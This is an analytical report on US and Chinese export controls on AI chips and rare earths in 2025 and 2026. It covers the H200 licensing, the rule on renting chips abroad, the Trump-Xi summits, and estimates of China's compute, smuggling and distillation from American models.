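In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a tiered system, with 18 countries in the top tier and fixed allocations of chips for many of the rest. A customer could also buy a small amount each year without a licence, which the White House put at "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

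On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in a press release, as Pillsbury recounts, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked Congress's chief auditor whether the press release legally counted as a rule, which the agency would have had to submit to Congress. The original rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Earlier controls still stopped exporters from selling the best chips to China or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but nothing clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting time on the same chips in Malaysia.

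In April 2025 the administration had also banned sales to China of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to fall just below the 2023 limits. It lifted the ban in July. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* presents this as part of a June deal in which Washington agreed to license H20 sales and lift several newer controls, and Beijing agreed to license rare earth exports.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was much better than any AI chip China could make in large numbers. He expected Huawei's manufacturer to produce only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that he wanted a limit set just above whatever Chinese factories could produce. Under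 this new kind of sliding scale, the limit would depend on the best Chinese chip, whereas the old scale set it at some level below the best American one. American firms could still compete for Chinese customers, who would gain little that they could not get at home. But officials would have to know how good Chinese chips were, and by December Moolenaar was disputing the administration's assessment of them.

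Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from the company's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. There was little revenue to share, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion. Beijing was reportedly steering state bodies away from Nvidia's chips, as Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) explains. Washington had reopened the market, but it could not make Chinese companies depend on American chips again if Beijing objected.

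### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in small amounts, in strong magnets, lasers and electronic parts. China refines most of the world's supply, which gives it a chokepoint of its own, and it already had the legal means to restrict exports. According to CSIS, Beijing modelled its 2020 Export Control Law heavily on the American system, and in 2023 it began requiring licences to export materials such as gallium, germanium and graphite.

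Trump announced unprecedentedly high tariffs on 2 April 2025. Beijing responded by requiring licences for several rare earths, and exports slowed immediately. In mid-May, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules. China then stopped all rare earth exports.

Washington retaliated with controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics that has no clear connection to national security. It also suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. CSIS considers both sides' measures outside the proper scope of export controls, because they were meant to impose costs and gain leverage. The June deal ended this round of retaliation.

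The next began on 29 September, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Until then, a subsidiary under another name escaped the restrictions unless officials listed it separately. The change closed what BIS's *News and Updates* calls a "significant loophole". But CSIS says Washington had at least implicitly promised in June to hold back new controls on China, so Beijing could easily see the new rule as a broken promise.

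On 9 October China announced a much broader system of controls on rare earths. It closely followed the methods that the United States had developed against Huawei and other Chinese companies.

| What the control covers | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | Foreign direct product rule | A similar rule for rare earths |
| Foreign goods containing the country's materials or parts | Threshold for American content | Threshold for Chinese rare earths |
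| Companies that a restricted company half owns | Affiliates rule of September 2025 | China's own 50% rule |

A South Korean company that put Chinese rare earths into a motor could have needed Beijing's permission to sell it to a customer in Germany, much as TSMC had needed Washington's permission to make chips for Huawei. For five years, American officials had relied on being almost the only ones who could control trade between companies in other countries this way.

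Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2025), Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, while Beijing suspended its October controls and promised general licences for shipments of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The White House went further in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), saying that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on these minerals. But China suspended the October rules without repealing them, as Washington did with the affiliates rule, so both governments could still bring their rules back. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension of the affiliates rule to end on 9 November 2026. BIS later moved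 that date to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026).

Both governments learned that China's chokepoint gave it leverage. According to CSIS, the United States then effectively paused any export control action that might seem to affect China. Beijing also used this leverage on other countries. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, and its shipments of rare earths there fell by 78% over the first two months.

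The American controls on chip-design software lasted only a few weeks, but they led Beijing to move funding to Chinese companies that write such software, and Beijing's sense of urgency remained after the controls ended. Licensing delays also hurt American exporters. In a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies in March 2026, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays.

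### The H200 that Washington offered and Beijing held back

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and said he had told Xi. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far better than the H20. The US government was to receive 25% of the proceeds. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration turned this share into a 25% tariff on chips entering the United States, Baker McKenzie explains. TSMC would make the chips in Taiwan and send them to the United States, where the government would collect the tariff before they went on to China.

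The formal rule followed in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a review of each application. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

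Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* gives the apparent reasoning. If Chinese companies could buy a good American chip, they would have less reason to develop their own, and the United States could stay ahead by withholding its newest designs. Huang had lobbied for months with a similar argument. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports Moolenaar's reply in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Moolenaar wrote that the decision rested partly on Huawei's recent progress, but that Huawei had made that progress with parts it obtained illegally through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip, made entirely in China, to be worse.

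If cheap access to the H200 would slow China's own chip industry, as the Americans reasoned, Beijing had a reason to limit that access. Chinese regulators met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many chips they needed, and considered making them buy Chinese processors as well. The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit* quotes Lutnick's testimony to a Senate hearing in April 2026 that no Chinese company had bought an H200, because Beijing was trying to keep investment focused on its domestic industry.

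The House Foreign Affairs Committee therefore caused surprise in November 2026 when it revealed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the total included some AMD chips and that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million between December 2025 and May 2026. Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies accounted for almost 31% of the approved chips: Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). Chris McGuire, who had helped design the 2022 controls, called this "astonishing".

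The two accounts are compatible because they cover different steps. To enter China, a chip needs a licence from Washington, an order from a buyer and permission from Beijing. The committee counted licences, while most of the earlier reports concerned the later steps.

| When | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 approved out of 3.4 million | American licences |
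| April 2026 | None bought | Purchases |
| May 2026 | None delivered, although about 10 companies had clearance | Deliveries |
| July 2026 | "Very few" | Shipments |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips | Nvidia's sales |
| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | Chips waiting to enter mainland China |

Some chips did get through. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would have been 100,000, or about 11% of the chips Washington had approved. Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion suggest a similar total, about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so most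 of them cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said that China had largely refused deliveries before then.

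### What a price tells the other side

When a government justifies a control by security alone, it signals to its rival that money won't get the control removed. The rival would have to change its behaviour, for example by letting inspectors check where the chips go, or wait until the technology is too old to matter. Once the government gives up a control in return for minerals or farm purchases, the rival learns that economic concessions can get a control lifted.

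Washington should give up a chip control only for something worth more than the harm it believes the control prevents. If it accepts trade concessions worth much less, Beijing can conclude that the danger was never that large, or that the officials who made the deal cared less about it than those who wrote the rule. Either way, Beijing has less reason to believe the next security warning. CSIS argues that allies will also hesitate to give up their own sales if Washington may reverse itself and leave them bearing the cost.

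Being able to trade controls for concessions also gives both governments a reason to create controls they don't need. If a new control does 1 unit of harm to the United States and 5 to China, Washington can gain by imposing it and then offering to remove it for a concession worth 3. The controls on ethane fit this pattern, since their only evident use was as something to give back. Beijing can do the same with controls on its minerals. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* concludes that by bartering with controls, the United States lost its ability to use them to protect national security. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) warned Trump against trading strategic advantages for "tactical stability".

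Negotiable controls do have an advantage, however. When Sullivan set the goal in 2022 of keeping the largest possible lead, Beijing had no concession to offer in return for relief. When Washington lets China buy restricted chips, it shows that it does not treat every Chinese gain as an American loss. That makes the contest less zero-sum, even if it makes American promises less reliable.

A government that loosens a control isn't necessarily bargaining. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 rule by saying that controls should change with technology. Under a sliding scale, Washington would eventually release a chip because it had aged. But Trump announced the H200 decision a few weeks after his truce with Xi and attached a fee that did nothing for security, so Beijing had good reason to see it as part of a bargain.

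Washington has also used access to chips to reward its partners. In July 2026 BIS let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive AI chips there without a licence. It cited the country's defence partnership with the United States, its support for an American military operation, and its efforts to prevent technology from being diverted. The Emirates also reaffirmed a promise to invest in American data centres.

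### The rule on renting chips abroad

BIS released its replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies were by then renting a substantial share of their computing power from data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia.

A licence is now required to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across all the chips in question. BIS already used this score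 to decide whether a single chip needed a licence. An H200 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Chips split between linked data centres count towards the same total.

Sellers must also find out how a data centre checks the companies that rent its chips, including who owns or controls those companies. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows about a forbidden use. The rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains AI models for a Chinese company.

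Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence if they want to continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The deadline is therefore 17 February 2027. BIS will review each application individually.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, such as the next video in a feed. The Chinese customer may use the chips only for this purpose, and the exporter must file a report. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. This makes the exemption hard to use for companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which run shops or video apps but also build advanced AI models.

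A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports monthly, and approved organisations in the United Arab Emirates have a separate exemption. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American companies operating data centres abroad get no exemption from the limit on renting to Chinese customers. The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips.

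The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had long advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Yet under the new rule, some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, when BIS restricted exports of chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now interprets those words to cover a data centre abroad if a Chinese company uses more than half of its computing power, and it wants companies that broke the 2023 restriction under this interpretation to report themselves. Guidance issued a few months earlier had confirmed that the 2023 restriction still applied to chips going to Chinese-owned companies abroad (Holland & Knight, 2026).

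The administration was apparently divided. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also leading the talks with China on trade and AI, so his department was now both helping to write the controls and negotiating with the country they targeted.

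Companies that serve Chinese developers reacted quickly to the rule. The Malaysian arm of the data-centre company Damac, which provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing, dropped a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major customer is ByteDance, hopes that American companies will make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. If chips that served Chinese developers now serve American ones, this part of the competition will be close to zero-sum. Some people in the industry expect smaller operators to smuggle their chips into China instead. BIS had only eight export control officers at embassies around the world in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026.

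China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

### Nvidia under scrutiny in Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the most influential advocate of selling the H200 to China.

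Committees in both houses of Congress expected him to testify in the first week of December, according to the Global Times. Lawmakers from both parties were asking whether he had helped supply Chinese customers. Before he resigned, Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been harmed, and China's foreign ministry had called the spying accusations "groundless", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

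Mint describes a large smuggling case that prosecutors were already pursuing. Their indictment accuses a company of buying at least $510 million worth of servers and sending them to China. In December 2025 an American export control officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check that the company still had its Nvidia-powered servers. According to the indictment, the officer saw only dummy servers with stickers taken from the real ones.

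Smuggling weakens the case for a controlled sale, because the January rule depended on officials and companies being able to track where chips went. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had already said the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expected both parties to support new legislation in the next Congress. A control written into law would be harder for a president to trade away.

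### Three summits in six months

While these disputes continued, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing visit was the first by an American president in nearly nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Technology got less attention. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views, calls the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a more hopeful view, that the meeting helped make discussion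 of AI more pragmatic.

AI was more prominent in Washington in September, when the two governments agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The November export rule even calls a program that recommends products an "SI tool". China's commerce ministry described a meeting that week between Bessent and the vice premier He Lifeng as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

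The incident channel could be useful if one country might mistake an AI system's action for an attack by the other. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

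Neither government agreed to limit the technology itself. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). He was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi's remark echoed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

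Xi's position was more cooperative in tone but committed China to very little, since he did not say how anyone would check that humans were in control. It also had diplomatic uses. In July China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". In Washington, Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests, even though his government was limiting imports of the H200. The two positions are consistent if Beijing wanted to be free to buy better chips and manufacturing equipment when it chose, without letting its companies depend on what Washington was willing to sell.

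Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a more ambitious plan to the Security Council. Countries would first ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally set up a global alert system. The United States and China skipped the first two steps and began with alerts, which require the least trust.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The leaders spoke for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and settled little of this. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and for human control, but did not mention chips.

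By then the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a system for reporting AI incidents, but it was still unclear what the system would cover or how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The most practical progress was on trade, where a new joint board had held its first meeting six days earlier. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents. Such institutions would be more durable than the personal relationship Trump relied on when he told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

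### Whether mutual chokepoints restrain or provoke

Each country can now seriously harm the other's industries. This could restrain them, as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War, because neither would want to start a fight that would hurt both. The Busan truce partly supports this idea. The two governments reached the truce within three weeks of China's October announcement, and for about a year Washington largely avoided new controls on China. Hu Xinyue, an analyst at RSIS in Singapore, expects Beijing to keep using rare earths mainly as a bargaining chip rather than for outright coercion.

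Unlike a missile, however, which can sit in its silo for decades and remain dangerous, a chokepoint weakens as customers find other suppliers. Suppose China could do 10 units of harm to the United States by cutting off rare earths today, and new mines and refineries elsewhere reduce that by 1 unit a year. After three years of restraint, China could still do 7 units of harm. If it cut off supplies now, frightened buyers would invest faster, and its power might fall by 3 units a year, leaving only 1 unit after three years. Beijing therefore has a reason to save the threat, but it loses some power either way. A government that expects a confrontation soon may prefer to act while it still can, as Matt Pottinger had urged Washington to do against Huawei.

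Threats also push the threatened country to depend less on its rival, as China did with chip-design software and AI processors. The truce may have given both countries time to do this. In April 2026 China issued regulations allowing it to retaliate against "discriminatory restrictions" on its supply chains, and Congress began considering a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools. Mutual dependence seems to have discouraged the most damaging steps in the short term while giving each government more reason to reduce that dependence.

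CSIS suggests that the two governments negotiate over export controls themselves, including how each adds companies to its lists and removes them, and how far its rules apply abroad. Such talks would be difficult, but they would give each side a better idea of which measures the other might treat as an attack.

The rule on renting chips tests the truce. In Busan, China agreed to keep exporting rare earths as long as Washington did not raise tariffs to prohibitive levels or expand an export control list aimed at Chinese companies. The new rule adds no names to that list, so Washington can argue that it has kept the agreement, but the rule may hurt Chinese companies more than the affiliates rule would have. Beijing threatened to retaliate, then went ahead with the summit. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before foreign data centres must have their licences, so Beijing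 must decide whether to extend it before knowing how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

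## What the chip controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese companies had been adapting to the chip controls for four years when Washington moved against rented chips in November 2026. People who disagree about whether the controls worked are often answering different questions. The controls may have reduced the compute available to Chinese developers, slowed the progress of Chinese models, and sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. All three could be true at once, since a country short of chips can still make good models, and the shortage can lead it to build factories.

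Each question requires a comparison with a China that never faced the controls, so before-and-after figures are not enough. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. That growth would not prove that the controls failed, because without them China's computing power might have grown by 90%, or by 150%.

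The effect of the chip controls on Chinese AI is harder to measure than the damage to American science. Researchers studying that damage could compare scientists who had Chinese co-authors with scientists who didn't, but there is no China without chip controls to use as a comparison. Much else also changed at the same time. ChatGPT raised demand for chips everywhere soon after the October 2022 rule, Chinese companies bought chips early because they expected to lose access, and Beijing later kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell.

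### Counting China's chips

Analysts measure compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, domestic production, reports of smuggling and estimated cloud rentals, and put China's total at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. That is roughly an eighth of the world's compute, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents. The next day, another ChinaTalk author estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got about 2.8 million. The second estimate adds only limited support to the first, because it relied on a lot of guesswork and its author already knew the first result.

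The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a higher estimate that October. It put China's compute at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented from foreign data centres. Rented chips provided nearly a quarter of it and smuggled chips a fifth, Hindustan Times reports. IFP made its forecast before the November rule on renting, so the forecast suggests how much compute the rule could take away. IFP expected rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents to 2.8 million, and that increase made up over 40% of all the growth it expected in 2027.

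ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the rule, estimates that China rents about a fifth of its compute. In April, before building a new model, the newsletter had put the share at more than a third. In the new model, the rented share is a third only among clusters large enough to train frontier models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. These figures imply that China has about 6 million in total, over a million more than IFP's estimate, though both counts were careful and made within weeks of each other.

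The number of chips smuggled into China is hard to estimate. The research group Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute. The main unknowns are how much smuggling escapes detection and how many of the missing chips ended up in China. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025), extrapolated from known cases, was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

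Customs records offer some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Rented chips are easier to find, because a large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell who is using them. Three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. There may be much more elsewhere. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents.

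The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes how, in 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it on hard drives, packing 15 in each suitcase.

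### How much China would have had without the controls

Prices are the best sign that the controls have made chips scarce. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Part of the difference pays smugglers for their risk, but buyers wouldn't pay the premium if they could easily get legal chips of similar quality.

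Licence applications also suggest strong demand. By May 2026, companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China. Most were probably H200s, which do as much arithmetic as H100s, so the requests came to about three quarters of all the compute IFP estimated China had. However, buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. Beijing then let in very few of the approved chips, so it caused some of the shortage itself, at least in 2026.

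Even without the chip controls, Chinese companies would probably have less compute than American ones, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates the future effects of different policies. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington blocked smuggling and unapproved renting and withdrew its H200 licences, the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030, the advantage would depend heavily on how well China's own chip factories do.

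| American advantage in compute, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chip factories would do equally well under either policy, strict enforcement clearly gives the United States a larger lead. But if strict enforcement makes them succeed, Washington could move from the top left of the table to the bottom right and gain nothing. How much the controls reduce China's compute in the long run therefore depends on whether they speed up its chip industry.

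### What DeepSeek spent, and on which chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. Much of the shock came from the widely repeated claim that R1 cost $6 million to train, when American companies were spending tens of millions.

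DeepSeek's own figure covered only the training of V3, the model from which it built R1. Its technical paper on V3 reports that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about 57 days. The paper explicitly leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and the figure doesn't cover salaries or the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. None of these figures shows what it would cost a new company to repeat the work.

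Both models relied on the H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*), a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* repeats as fact an outside estimate that DeepSeek has 50,000 chips: 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the estimate is right, all but the H100s, or four fifths of the total, were chips that Nvidia had designed to be legal in China.

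Jensen Huang and many others concluded from DeepSeek's success that the controls had failed. Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had used chips the first rule should have stopped. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 limit on link speed could not keep a skilled company from training a model close to the frontier. But officials had dropped that limit more than a year before V3 appeared, so V3 did not test the rules that replaced it. A cheap training run also doesn't show that chips don't matter, because a company that gets more out of each chip can also do more with every extra one.

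### Efficiency, stockpiles and copying

IFP estimates that American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, yet by most measures the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Efficient methods, chips bought in advance, and copying from American models could each explain the small gap, and each explanation would have different implications for the controls.

Some argue that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute. Around major American policy announcements, developers also made more "forks", or copies to work on, of open software for language models. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American ones. Hugging Face's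 *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of China's innovations. These findings are correlations from years when interest in language models was rising everywhere, so the controls may explain only part of the change.

Efficiency also does little to close a gap if both sides benefit from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. This helps labs with little compute keep up, but ideas also spread the other way. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them too. If a trick doubles what everyone can do with a chip, the lab with 16 times the compute keeps its 16-fold advantage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that richer labs are more likely to find such tricks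 first because they can run more experiments.

Stockpiles probably explain more of the early years. In 2024, roughly 1 million Nvidia chips reached China legally while Huawei made about 200,000 of its own, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. At first, the controls reduced the quality of the chips China could buy more than their number. Chinese labs later found newer chips, which helps explain why they did not fall further behind as their old ones aged. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The labs can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

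The dispute over copying concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should give American labs a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of that gap. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead, and the 6.5 months gained from distillation equal two doublings, or four times as many chips. By the same rule, if the controls have halved the compute of Chinese labs, they have set those labs back about three months.

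This estimate rests on little direct evidence. IFP drew partly on DeepSeek's experiments, in which training a small model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The experiments show that distillation works, but DeepSeek was copying its own model, and a small model has much more to learn than one near the frontier. Saif Khan, who helped design the 2022 controls, reached a similar figure and thinks China's lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

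There is better evidence that copying happens on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats such efforts as a national campaign to extract American capabilities. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and their output sometimes identifies them as Claude or ChatGPT. However, text written by American models is now all over the internet, and a developer could collect some of it by accident.

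Anthropic competes with the accused firms and favours strict controls, so both sides have an interest in the matter. Beijing rejects the charge. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese developer Moonshot credits design changes for the improvement in its Kimi K3 model. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that distillation could not fully explain Chinese progress. Even IFP's estimate is consistent with that, since talent, published research and rented chips all help.

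Tighter limits on distillation and rented compute are now putting Chinese AI companies to a real test. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, is late, and a source told Reuters that the rule on renting compute, which came after the safeguards, could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas compute.

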